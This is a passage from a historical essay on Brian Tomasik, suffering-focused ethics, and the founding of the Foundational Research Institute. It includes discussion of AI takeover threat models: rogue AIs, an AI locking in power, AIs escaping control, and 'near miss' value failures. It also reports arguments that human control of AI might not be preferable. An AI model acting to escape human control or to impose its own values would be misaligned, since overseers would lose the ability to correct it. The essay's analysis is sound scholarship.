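Tomasik wrote that the essay drew heavily on Shulman's ideas, including the point that people who dislike risk have more reason to cooperate. If a thousand people who each wanted only one immortal copy of themselves fought for control of the galaxy, each would have a one in a thousand chance of success, but a compromise could satisfy all of them with almost no sacrifice. Shulman had also persuaded Tomasik to cooperate in the first place, and the dated texts suggest that this changed his position as well as his tone. In March 2013 he recommended alliances mainly for the influence and goodwill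 they would bring, but by July he was willing to let others colonize space in the hope that they would maintain safeguards against suffering.

Tomasik acknowledged that these bargains favour the powerful. Wild animals and simulated minds can't bargain, so they get only what their advocates can win for them. Enforcement is a bigger problem, because suffering reducers would give up their opposition now, while the colonists would have to keep their side of the deal for millions of years. The race to build advanced AI may also have a single winner, who wouldn't need anyone's cooperation afterwards. Tomasik considered it urgent to research how compromise could work in those conditions.

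### Is the cooperation only tactical?

Nearly all these reasons appeal to what suffering reducers would get in return. Someone who wants to colonize space might reasonably ask what suffering reducers would do if they could stop colonization secretly and permanently, with no risk of retaliation. Tomasik's imaginary button is such a case, and he had said he would press it.

In his 2014 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he argued against cheating in secret because one mistake could ruin a group's reputation and people often give themselves away without realizing it. He thought it better to become someone who truly wants to help people with other values, whether or not anyone is watching. This argument is good for ordinary life, where people deal with one another repeatedly and are bad at hiding their intentions, but it is weaker for a single decisive act. He also described the rule against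 harming other people's projects as less strict than the rules against lying and stealing.

He also gave a reason to cooperate that applies even when no one is watching. With different genes and experiences, he would have held his opponents' values, and he might still adopt them after hearing better arguments. Their views are therefore some evidence that his own are mistaken. He thought the case for cooperation was strong enough without this reason. Caspar Oesterheld later added an argument based on correlated decisions. If beings elsewhere in the multiverse reason as we do but have different values, our helping others, even in secret, is evidence that they will help us. This argument works only if such beings exist and care about what happens here.

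A less tactical answer appears in *Short Review on Part I*, a discussion on the EA Forum. One participant calls it a "common misconception" that people with suffering-focused views should approve of killing or try to destroy the world. A person can prioritize reducing suffering and also hold other moral principles, such as one against killing, which would apply even when nobody could retaliate. A strict negative utilitarian can't give this answer, because on that view only suffering counts. Such a person can promise not to use violence and have excellent reasons to keep the promise, but those reasons all depend on predicting that breaking it would lead to more suffering.

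## Why did attention move from wildlife to artificial intelligence?

In December 2012 Tomasik described on Felicifia what he planned to do about the future he feared. He thought the two most effective changes in people's values would be concern for wild animals and concern for suffering subroutines and other artificial minds, which people might ignore because they don't look or act human. He was working with friends to create a charity for wild animals, and wrote that in a few years he might "also" turn to artificial minds. By May 2014 he had written a long essay on artificial intelligence.

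He had been reading about AI since before he published anything on wild animals. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), he recalls that a friend recommended a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil in autumn 2005. The book introduced him to the "singularity", the idea that machines will overtake human intelligence and transform the world, and he assumed Kurzweil was crazy. In 2006 he started following the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), though he was embarrassed to mention its name. He switched his degree to computer science in 2007, and the machine-learning textbooks made him more sceptical, because the programs looked like "just a bunch of hacks". Then he studied cognitive science and decided that brains were also made of simple, dumb-looking parts. By about 2009 human-level AI seemed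 plausible to him, but his view of how much altruists should do about it changed only after 2012.

### Spreading values

Tomasik's first plan was to change what people care about. *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk* (Tomasik, 6 April 2013) argues that even people who want humanity to colonize space should often choose spreading their values over preventing extinction. His example, Bob, wants to fill the universe with utilitronium, essentially another name for hedonium. Most people find the idea pointless or horrifying, so humanity's survival alone probably won't give Bob what he wants.

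Let *P* be the probability that humans colonize space. Of the *N* people competing to shape the result, *U* want utilitronium. If a universe full of it is worth 1 to Bob and any other universe is worth nothing, the future's expected value to him is:

*P* × *U*/*N*

Raising *P* by one percent helps Bob as much as raising *U* by one percent, so he should work on whichever is easier to raise. Tomasik guessed that an organisation with a budget of millions would be lucky to improve the odds of survival by 0.1 percent, while a similar budget might increase the number of supporters by 1 to 10 percent. Advocacy would then be 10 to 100 times more effective, but this advantage shrinks as a cause gains supporters. If 50 million people already supported utilitronium, 50,000 converts would increase their number by only 0.1 percent.

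Tomasik also considered a Bob who gives other futures a small value, *E*. If work on extinction raises *P* by *X* percent and advocacy raises *U* by *Y* percent, the value of the first divided by the value of the second is roughly:

(*X*/*Y*) × (1 + *E* ÷ (*U*/*N*))

With 5,000 supporters among 500 million people and *E* at 0.0001, the second bracket is 11. Advocacy is still much better than preventing extinction if *Y* is 1,000 times *X*, which Tomasik thought possible for such a small group. But if Bob values an ordinary human future at a tenth of a utilitronium one, the bracket is about 10,000, and preventing extinction is about ten times better than advocacy. The argument therefore works only for people who think that nearly everything others want to do with the universe is close to worthless. Tomasik himself didn't need the argument, since he doubted that survival was good at all.

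One objection was that advocacy today will have no effect in the distant future because values drift. Tomasik agreed that this was very likely, but he saw some chance that within a few centuries a singleton would lock in the values of the time indefinitely. He also rejected the hope that wiser descendants would find the right values unaided. He argued that survival forces organisms to become more intelligent, but nothing similar pushes them towards the things he cared about.

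In the Felicifia thread *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, Arepo mostly agreed but found "values spreading" too narrow. Arepo wanted to count anything that makes life better if humanity survives, including a habit such as holding doors open, if each person who picks it up passes it on to more than one other. Tomasik answered that people already approve of holding doors, whereas utilitronium needed direct advocacy. Hedonic Treader advised dropping the word "utilitronium" and describing simulated people doing things they love, on hardware as small as a USB stick. Hedonic Treader added that most people reject even that, which is a reason to doubt that supporters would be easy to find.

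Other readers asked who was funding all the work on extinction that Tomasik assumed was happening. He replied that efforts against nuclear proliferation and pandemics count, and that governments would spend more after smaller disasters. One reader thought relying on this was dangerous in the case of AI, because the first system to escape control might be impossible to stop. Tomasik expected many weaker systems to cause havoc first.

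That June, Christiano (2013) made a different objection in *Against moral advocacy*. He thought changing society's long-term values was far-fetched, but he mainly argued that it wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it worked. As Baumann later summarised the reasoning in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, if every group promotes its own values, their efforts cancel out and everyone has wasted resources. Tomasik resisted this argument at first, but later added a note disagreeing with any parts of his own essay that encouraged people to defect against others. He still defended offering arguments and thought experiments that help people discover what they care about.

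Baumann replied to Christiano that altruistic values are rarely exact opposites, and that widening moral concern usually doesn't interfere with other people's aims. This seems truer of artificial minds than of wild animals. Reducing wild animals' suffering could conflict with the aims of the hundreds of organisations that work to preserve wilderness, whereas in 2013 nobody was campaigning against reducing suffering in software.

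### Could an AI work out the right values by itself?

If an AI might lock in one set of values, its makers have to choose them. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV. The AI would work out what people would want if they had thought longer and understood more, combine the results and act on those rather than on what people want now. People often asked Tomasik why CEV wouldn't resolve his concerns about wild animals, lab universes and sentient simulations without any campaigning.

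Tomasik gave two answers in *CEV: a utilitarian critique*. Someone else posted the article on LessWrong because Tomasik was too busy to reply to comments. It was online by 27 January 2013, when a comment elsewhere on the site linked to it, so it came a little before his essay on spreading values. He admitted that he knew CEV mostly from the 2004 paper, which Yudkowsky already considered obsolete.

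He first answered that nobody would build it. He expected an army to give its AI goals that kept its own country dominant, and a company's AI to reflect the company. He thought it better to make concern for wild animals so ordinary over the next 50 to 100 years that even generals and executives would share some of it. At this point, his campaign for wildlife was also a plan for influencing AI.

His second answer was that he might hate the result. CEV consults humans, so an animal's suffering counts only as far as humans would care about it after reflection. Tomasik asked why it should leave out animals, the dead and people who were never born, and said that whoever decides whom to consult has already put their own values into the process. There are also countless ways to extrapolate a person's wishes, and small differences in method could change the outcome drastically. Some people want to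 spread life regardless of suffering, keep nature free from interference, or see sinners burn forever. He hoped learning more would change some of their minds but didn't expect it to change them all, since people who have thought hard about abortion still disagree.

The replies were mixed:

- One commenter expected victims' wishes to outweigh those of people who want them tortured, and thought most people cared more about animals than their diets suggest, since meat-eaters also pass laws against cruelty. A reply that is evidently Tomasik's pointed to the popularity of environmentalism and the near absence of groups working against suffering in nature.
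- Another argued that leaving out some people's values would turn AI development into a race, because every group would want to launch its own AI first. Mistakes made in a hurry could matter far more than small differences in values.
- A third saw no reason to expect incoherent human wishes to become coherent, and wanted the proposal's supporters to produce an actual algorithm before anyone gambled the future on it.
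- A fourth noted that if every mind had equal weight, people could win by copying themselves faster than everyone else.

I think the point about racing is the best of these, because it gives even someone with unusual values a reason to accept a process that includes everybody. In an update dated 2013–2014, Tomasik had become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise, though he still thought pure CEV was unlikely and feared the conclusions it might produce.

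### The 2014 essay on AI

Tomasik had already suggested that suffering in computers could far exceed suffering in animals. In the May 2014 essay, he gave more direct reasons for working on AI. He wrote that AI would decide the galaxy's long-term future because the most intelligent systems would direct whatever other technologies existed. He also argued that AI could make power permanent. A king's servants may rebel, but a computer can reprogram its servants to want to obey, so the main threat to a ruling AI would be attack from outside.

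The subject was also neglected. Tomasik had found no detailed analysis of what AI meant for people who care most about preventing suffering. Organisations working on AI safety mainly feared extinction and the loss of a flourishing human future. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk into the news later in 2014, Tomasik noted that this had happened far sooner than he had imagined. The publicity weakened the case for general work on AI safety, since others would now do it, but few of the newcomers were asking about suffering.

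Much of the essay concerns how quickly AI would arrive. Tomasik had long accepted Yudkowsky's idea of a "hard takeoff", in which one program rapidly improves itself and overtakes everyone. Early in 2014 a friend persuaded him that limits on computing power made this unlikely. Tomasik also cited the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who argued that such a program would have to outpace the whole world economy, and would do better to specialize and sell its services. Tomasik came to expect a "soft takeoff", with many sectors of society changing together.

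The speed of takeoff affects whom altruists should try to influence. In a hard takeoff, the values of a few programmers might alone determine the outcome, while in a soft one governments, companies and public opinion would matter too. A soft takeoff could still end badly. Tomasik compared the world economy to a paperclip maximizer because it grows and improves itself to produce output that no single person chose, and he thought machines might gain control in the same gradual way.

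By 2026, two of his dates for AI progress looked much too late. He put the median arrival of human-level AI about 90 years away, and in one scenario digital assistants do not match a human secretary at most tasks until 2065.

### A paperclip maximizer or a humane AI?

Tomasik argued that a paperclip-maximizing AI might cause suffering while pursuing its goal. It would need workers, scientific experiments and plans for meeting aliens, and any of these might involve minds that suffer. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might otherwise hope for such a machine, because it would kill everything on Earth, mine other planets and leave a galaxy of objects that feel nothing.

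He compared such a machine with an AI that reflected human values, using numbers he called "made-up". The units are arbitrary, and negative values represent suffering. He didn't add up the numbers, so the totals are mine.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme behaviour, such as spending everything on one question in physics | −10 | |
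| Creating more universes or far more computation | −100 | −70 |
| Simulations people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | | −15 |
| Simulations of nature | | −3 |
| Real wild animals, on Earth and elsewhere | | −0.2 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

The human-inspired AI scores slightly worse. But elsewhere in the essay Tomasik says a first guess may favour it, and in his list of projects he says controlled AI seems more likely to be good than bad. He revised the page until 2019, so he may have changed some figures without changing the text. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the gap of 18 is smaller than several of the individual guesses. If simulations that people value for their own sake scored −80 instead of −100, the order would reverse.

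The guess for the suffering of real wild animals is less than a thousandth of the figure in the human-inspired column. Even with simulated nature included, wildlife makes up only about 1 percent. Anyone who believed these numbers would have a strong reason to prioritize AI over wildlife.

The table also leaves out some possibilities that could matter more than anything in it. Some AIs might aim to reduce something. A machine built to eliminate cancer, for example, might aim for a smaller multiverse, with fewer places where cancer could occur. Tomasik suggested that its score for creating universes might be +50 instead of −100, which would improve the rogue total from −210 to −60. He guessed that such "minimizers" were less common than maximizers but didn't know by how much.

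An AI with almost the right values could be worse than either a paperclip maximizer or an AI under human control. For example, its designers might want vast numbers of happy simulated people, but the AI might simulate them badly to save computing power, and they would go mad. A paperclip maximizer would almost never do this, because paperclips are nothing like people, and humans who kept control could notice the mistake and stop it. The danger is therefore greatest when safety research gets an AI's values close to human values but fails to keep humans in charge.

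Suppose a rogue AI with random goals scores −1, a well-controlled one −0.5 and a near miss −10. If safety research turned ten random failures into nine successes and one near miss, the total would fall from −10 to −14.5. Nobody knows whether near misses would be that bad or that common, but the example shows how better safety research could increase expected suffering.

It is also unclear how many minds a paperclip maximizer would need. Once its factories were running, they might be as monotonous as human ones, with a few intelligent supervisors and little that could suffer. Humans want novelty, which takes more thinking and probably more sentience. But an AI whose goal was to make only one paperclip per planet might be worse than one whose goal was to make as many as possible, because it would have many resources left over for checking and experimenting.

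Tomasik expected altruists to take five to ten years to decide whether they wanted human-controlled AI. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding quotes Tomasik's later estimate of 52 percent in favour of human control to illustrate a debate that has reached no clear consensus.

### What Tomasik recommended instead

Tomasik gave research on the question 10 out of 10 in a list of possible AI projects because the answer was so uncertain. He gave the same score to "fail-safe" designs, which would spread less suffering if humans lost control of an AI. Such an AI might have simple goals or a reason to stay on Earth. He saw a problem with the second idea, because anyone able to stop an AI from colonizing space could probably have controlled it in the first place.

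Ordinary work on controlling AI scored 4. Influencing the morals of the people likely to control it scored only 2, the same as promoting CEV, because Tomasik thought that pushing one's own values was uncooperative and that ethics already received more attention than other basic questions about AI. This was a bigger change from his early 2013 position than the move from wildlife to AI. He had wanted to convert the people who would one day build AI, but now he mainly wanted to find out which kinds of AI would cause the least suffering.

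Baumann pointed out that work on AI depends on fairly detailed predictions about one technology, while spreading compassion could help in many different futures. He still leaned towards working on technology directly if someone could find a project that was practical and reliably good.

### Did AI replace wildlife?

Tomasik's own record suggests that he added AI to his work on animals.

| Date | Wildlife | AI and digital minds |
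|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Lists the spread of wild animals as a future danger | Lists simulations and subroutines beside it |
| December 2012 | Is helping to create a charity | May take up artificial minds later |
| January 2013 | Wants a successful movement for wild animals | Hopes it will influence the people who build AI |
| May 2014 | | Writes the AI essay |
| November 2015 | Publishes his main wild-animal essay in a journal | Thinks work on human-level AI may matter somewhat less than he had believed |
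| June 2016 | Uses insects on lawns as his example of short-term help | Uses simulated ecosystems as his example of long-term help |

According to EA Forum, he also served on the board of Animal Charity Evaluators from 2012 to 2015, so he remained involved with animal charities after helping to start an institute concerned with the far future. His doubts in November 2015 came from a growing belief that AI would develop slowly and look more like the internet than a single agent. He still thought some early research was worthwhile, partly because he might be wrong.

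Other people continued the work on wild animals, including Horta in 2015 and Groff and Ng in 2019. Their work did not depend on Tomasik's forecasts about computers, so they had no reason to stop when his interests widened.

Concern for future suffering predated the turn to AI, so the change was also not a move from present to future suffering. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) defines "far-future fanaticism" as the view that helping anyone today matters almost entirely through its effects on the distant future. He says he probably believed something like it from about 2006 to about 2013, a period that includes the years when he wrote most about wildlife and the 2009 essay in which he ranked the future above the present. He became less sure of this view at about the time he turned to AI.

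Tomasik's main argument against fanaticism came from Bostrom's simulation argument. If advanced civilizations run many short simulations of people like us, most copies of any given person may be living in them. When that person decides to help someone nearby, all the copies do the same, but only those outside the simulations can affect the real far future. Suppose the far future seems 10^30 times as important as the present, and there are 10^20 simulated Earths for every real one. Short-term help is then repeated 10^20 times, and the far future's advantage shrinks to a factor of 10^10. In Tomasik's rough calculation, the far future was still several orders of magnitude more important. He concluded that the question needed more research, and that nobody should be quick to believe that one good deed matters 10^30 times more than another.

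The people around him didn't all agree on how much to prioritize AI. Gloor (2016), in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, argued that machines smarter than humans would plausibly be better at preserving themselves and their goals, which made influencing those goals attractive. Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Gloor paragraph by paragraph.

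## How did German-speaking groups turn the essays into organised research?

Until 2013 Tomasik wrote his essays in his spare time, and no organisation paid anyone to study how much suffering the future might contain. The Foundational Research Institute gradually began paying for this research, though it had very little money. By 2015 it was working through a group in Basel whose other projects included campaigns for vegetarian canteen meals and a charity for poker players.

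### From secular humanism to effective altruism

The Basel group was GBS Schweiz, the Swiss chapter of the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung, a German foundation that promotes secular humanism. The group's leaders included Adriano Mannino, Jonas Vollmer and Lukas Gloor. Caviola, another early figure, co-founded and once directed the foundation that later took over the group's work. In 2012 he gave a talk at the University of St. Gallen on how students could choose careers that would do the most good, and on the cognitive biases that might stop them.

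The Felicifia forum had a small part in this. In June 2012 Anthis used it to announce a network of student groups, soon called The High Impact Network, or THINK. By 2014 groups at the universities of St. Gallen and Bern were using that name. Together with a freethinkers' group at the University of Basel, they held 40 talks and meetups that year.

The German foundation supported the new movement too. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's *Effektiver Altruismus* introduces the movement with Peter Singer's story of a child drowning in a pond. Most people would ruin a 500-euro suit to save the child, so valuing 500 euros of personal luxury above saving people elsewhere would be inconsistent. The page recommends charities that treat parasitic worms, hand out mosquito nets, give cash to poor families or compare animal charities. None of the charities it describes works on the far future, so a newcomer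 would not have learned about Tomasik's main concern from the page.

GBS Schweiz worked alongside a second association, Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH). EACH obtained tax-deductible status first, so it received some of the large early donations and hired some of the staff. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, GBS Schweiz transferred all its activities and money to the new foundation in November 2015, and EACH dissolved on 15 December. The German foundation handed over its share of the project at the end of 2017.

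### Canteen meals and poker winnings

GBS Schweiz launched Sentience Politics in 2013 to reduce animal suffering through policy papers and ballot initiatives. The project accounted for about a quarter of the group's spending that year. It campaigned for more vegetarian and vegan meals in public canteens, reasoning that a change in the law could affect far more meals than persuading people one at a time. In Zurich, 60 percent of voters approved a compromise version of the canteen proposal in 2017, but in Basel 67 percent voted against the proposal in 2018.

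Raising for Effective Giving began in July 2014 at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. Its members were professional players who promised part of their winnings to effective charities, and about 50 soon joined. The organisers thought poker players would understand effective altruism easily, because a good player already decides by expected value. Over the years the project raised more than $14 million and spent just over $500,000, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation. More than $3.5 million of the money raised went to reducing risks from new technologies.

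The two Swiss associations' accounts show that research played only a small part at first. Amounts are in Swiss francs, and the 2015 column also includes the new foundation.

| Project | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other charities | 494,935 | 728,067 |
| Movement building and operations (2014); outreach (2015) | 110,894 | 131,413 |
| Sentience Politics | 112,524 | 112,431 |
| Raising for Effective Giving | 47,812 | 75,166 |
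| Research (2014); Foundational Research Institute (2015) | 29,204 | 72,261 |
| **Total** | **795,369** | **1,119,338** |

The grants are poor evidence of the leaders' priorities, because Swiss donors could name a foreign charity, give through the group and deduct the gift from their taxes. In 2014 the board followed all of these donors' wishes. Excluding grants, research rose from about 10 percent of spending in 2014 to 18 percent in 2015.

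### Why did suffering come first?

The foundation describes its projects as attempts to do the most good "in terms of reducing suffering". But secular humanism and effective altruism don't require anyone to put suffering before happiness, and neither does the foundation's charter, whose stated purpose is to improve the lives of as many sentient beings as possible.

Animal advocacy is probably part of the explanation. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung had given Singer a prize and had run its own campaign for basic rights for great apes. It justified Sentience Politics by pointing out that humans slaughter about 60 billion farm animals a year, and that most of them have miserable lives. Anyone who counts those animals will find it harder to believe that happiness outweighs suffering.

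The group also used factory farming as a model of how the future could go wrong. In *Our Mission*, a statement of the institute's aims from about June 2016, Gloor compared modern attitudes to animals with those of the Middle Ages, when people tortured animals for public amusement. Attitudes have improved greatly since then, but humans now harm vastly more animals because better veterinary medicine, nutrition and chemistry have made intensive farming cheap. Gloor feared something similar "scaled up with space-faring technology" and AI.

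This argument challenges Shulman's hope that the trend against cruelty would continue, because it implies that harm can grow despite that trend. But it is only one example, and Gloor conceded that cultured meat might make animal farming obsolete. If it does, the same history will support Pearce's view that people become kind once kindness requires little sacrifice.

Some members came to the subject through philosophy. Jonathan Leighton, a former research scientist who wrote for the group's blog, had argued in a book that reducing human and animal suffering should be the highest ethical priority, as GBS Schweiz's *Jonathan Leighton* records. In a March 2015 post, he argued that people must question assumptions inherited from earlier generations if they want their good intentions to have an effect. In a talk the same year, Caviola said that people mostly support causes their own group already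 accepts, and that moral progress depends on a few who are willing to face the social consequences. An audience that believed this would be less inclined to dismiss concern for insects or suffering software because it sounded strange.

These accounts explain what members believed better than why the view was so common among them. Effective altruists in Oxford knew about factory farms and read the same philosophers, yet many expected a happy future. Tomasik's essays may have drawn people who already agreed with him, and their small circle of friends may have reinforced the view, but this is a guess.

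Thomas Metzinger had warned about artificial suffering independently of Tomasik. He sat on the foundation's academic advisory board from December 2018 to March 2020, before his 2021 paper on the subject.

### How the institute began

On 11 July 2013 Tomasik started a Facebook poll to name a new organisation that would research future suffering, according to Timelines. The organisation dates its founding to that month. It registered a web address on 30 August, and Tomasik left Microsoft in October to concentrate on research. The oldest archived copy of its website is from April 2014.

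According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency*, the institute had no expenses in its first months, in 2013, when volunteers did all the work, and it spent $28,422 in 2014. GBS Schweiz and EACH reported spending a similar amount on research in 2014, partly on work with the institute and partly on a blog called Crucial Considerations. The two figures may include some of the same spending, so adding them could count it twice.

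Tomasik says he raised the institute's entire 2015 budget and hired its first full-time employee. He also spent part of that year building a model to predict house prices for a property company in Seattle. The two Swiss associations carried out the institute's activities in 2015. GBS Schweiz paid 64,039 of the 72,261 francs and EACH paid the rest. GBS Schweiz's *Brian Tomasik* describes him as the institute's director, and GBS Schweiz called him "our researcher" when it posted his interviews about wild animals in February 2015. By October 2016 his title was research lead.

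The Effective Altruism Foundation now says it founded the institute in 2013, and the institute says it began as one of the foundation's projects. Neither statement can be literally true, because the foundation took over from the Swiss associations only in 2015. Tomasik calls himself a co-founder, and in 2014 GBS Schweiz described its research as a collaboration with the institute. The records best fit a small volunteer project that worked with the Swiss group from early on and had become part of it by 2015.

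The foundation's board soon made research a priority. In 2016 it gave the institute half of the 877,918 francs it had received in unrestricted donations. Donors who chose a project gave the institute only 14 percent of their money, preferring Sentience Politics and Raising for Effective Giving. Including other income, the institute's share was about 567,000 francs, nearly eight times what the Swiss groups had spent on it in 2015.

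A reported 2015 grant to Kaj Sotala probably wasn't part of this growth. Timelines notes that Sotala, "who is at FRI", received the money from the Future of Life Institute, in its first round of funding for AI safety research. Issa Rice compiled the timeline in about 2018, so the phrase may describe where Sotala worked by then. If Tomasik raised the entire 2015 budget, the grant Sotala received that summer was probably for separate work.

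### What the institute planned to study

The institute's first publications were mostly Tomasik's. They included his 2013 essays on compromise, the 2013 dialogue on suffering subroutines, and the long 2014 essay on AI. The institute also put older pieces on its website, such as the 2009 essay on wild animals. Its own contribution was a list of questions for other people to work on.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open Research Questions* is undated, but the surviving version refers to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay from December 2015, so it shows the agenda at the very end of the period or slightly later. It gives the four main topics priority scores out of ten.

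| Topic | Score | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering from AI that humans do or don't control | 10 | How much of its resources would an AI use for learning and other means to its goal? |
| Suffering-focused ethics | 8 | If someone would accept a day of torture for ten extra happy years, what does that show? |
| How advanced AI will arrive | 6 | Would publishing an AI's code make humans more or less likely to keep control? |
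| Anthropic reasoning | 4 | If we seem to live at an unusually influential time, should we doubt that the far future will happen? |

Most of these questions came from the earlier essays. Tomasik had tried to answer the top question in 2014 with invented numbers, which the agenda calls "just a start". It proposes replacing his two kinds of AI with a longer list. For example, humans might control an AI democratically, through a dictatorship or through economic competition, and each might lead to a different amount of suffering. The question about torture continues the argument over Tomasik's minute at the stake.

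The topics without a score include wild animals, suffering in physics, and the chance that aliens would colonize whatever humans left empty. One wildlife question that could have embarrassed the group's own campaigners is whether promoting vegetarianism increases support for preserving wilderness more than it increases concern for the animals living there. If it does, then on Tomasik's view, a successful campaign for vegetarian canteens might add to suffering in nature.

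The agenda covers governments in more depth than the essays had. Its questions include how countries have restricted chemical and nuclear weapons, and whether the same methods could slow a race to build AI. Others are how privacy laws might have to change so that inspectors could find people building dangerous AI in secret, and how to stop such surveillance from becoming abusive. The agenda also gives reasons for and against publishing AI code. More people could check the code for mistakes, and safety researchers would no longer have to guess what companies were doing. But people with bad intentions could run it too, and AI might arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

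Some of the institute's proposed work was modest. It wanted summaries of existing research on several topics added to Wikipedia, where Tomasik had already written 16 articles, and it wanted to know what share of the public holds suffering-focused views.

By mid-2016 Gloor was describing smarter-than-human AI as the institute's main focus. He also promised that if more research seemed unlikely to change the institute's conclusions, it would stop researching and spend its remaining money acting on them.

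### Criticism and replies

Ord had attacked negative utilitarianism five months before the institute began, but the institute's stated position was milder than the version he criticised most strongly. Gloor wrote that the institute also valued happiness and people's life goals, and claimed only that large amounts of happiness cannot "easily" outweigh extreme suffering. This position avoids Ord's objection about the joyful utopia but doesn't answer his question about how to measure happiness and suffering on one scale.

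Another objection was that if the people who control the future care about both happiness and suffering, the happiness they could create would probably exceed the suffering anyone could prevent. Even someone who gives suffering a little extra weight might then do better to work on human survival. In their 2016 paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor agreed that this was a valid concern but said it left out how hard each task is. To fill the future with happiness and avoid vast suffering, people have to get nearly everything right, which the paper compares to hitting a bull's-eye. Avoiding only the worst outcomes may be easier. They also reported that no other organisation had made such outcomes its main focus, so the first few researchers might find useful work that nobody had tried.

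The second reply is stronger, because so few people worked in the field that there were probably still easy discoveries to make. The first depends on knowing in advance which actions make the worst outcomes less likely, and Tomasik's worry about AIs with almost the right values shows how easily a sensible precaution could backfire.

Althaus and Gloor also suggested that people neglect these risks for psychological reasons. Preventing extinction protects one's own family and offers hope of a utopia, while thinking about vast suffering every day is demoralizing. This may well explain why few people chose the work, but it doesn't mean that those who stayed away were wrong in their forecasts. People who spend their days imagining torture may also come to overestimate how much of it there will be.

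In July 2017, Mike Johnson argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the institute should rethink its approach to consciousness. He objected to "Type-A materialism", the view that once science has explained what a brain does, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. Tomasik holds a version of this view. The dispute matters for an organisation that wants to reduce suffering, because researchers who apply the word "conscious" differently will measure success differently.

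Caviola raised a more personal concern the same year in a talk called "Against Naive Effective Altruism". He warned that people who try to calculate the most good they can do may neglect those around them, make bad life choices, harm their own mental health or become fanatics. He was speaking about the whole movement, but the warning applies especially to people who believe that astronomical amounts of suffering depend on what they do.

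### What became of the group's projects

Several of the Swiss projects became independent. Sentience Politics did so in 2017, and its research division became the Sentience Institute. Anthis helped to found the institute, which studies how people come to care about more kinds of beings. Another of the foundation's projects, Wild Animal Suffering Research, merged with Utility Farm in 2019 to form the Wild Animal Initiative. The subject of Tomasik's 2009 essay then had its own research organisation, separate from the one that studied AI.

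The Foundational Research Institute moved to London and in March 2020 became the Center on Long-Term Risk, as Vollmer (2020) announced in *EAF/FRI are now the center on long-term risk (CLR)*. It has been an independent British charity since the end of 2021, and the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* lists its 2024 spending as about £2.4 million. It now studies malevolent personalities in AI models and ways to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems.
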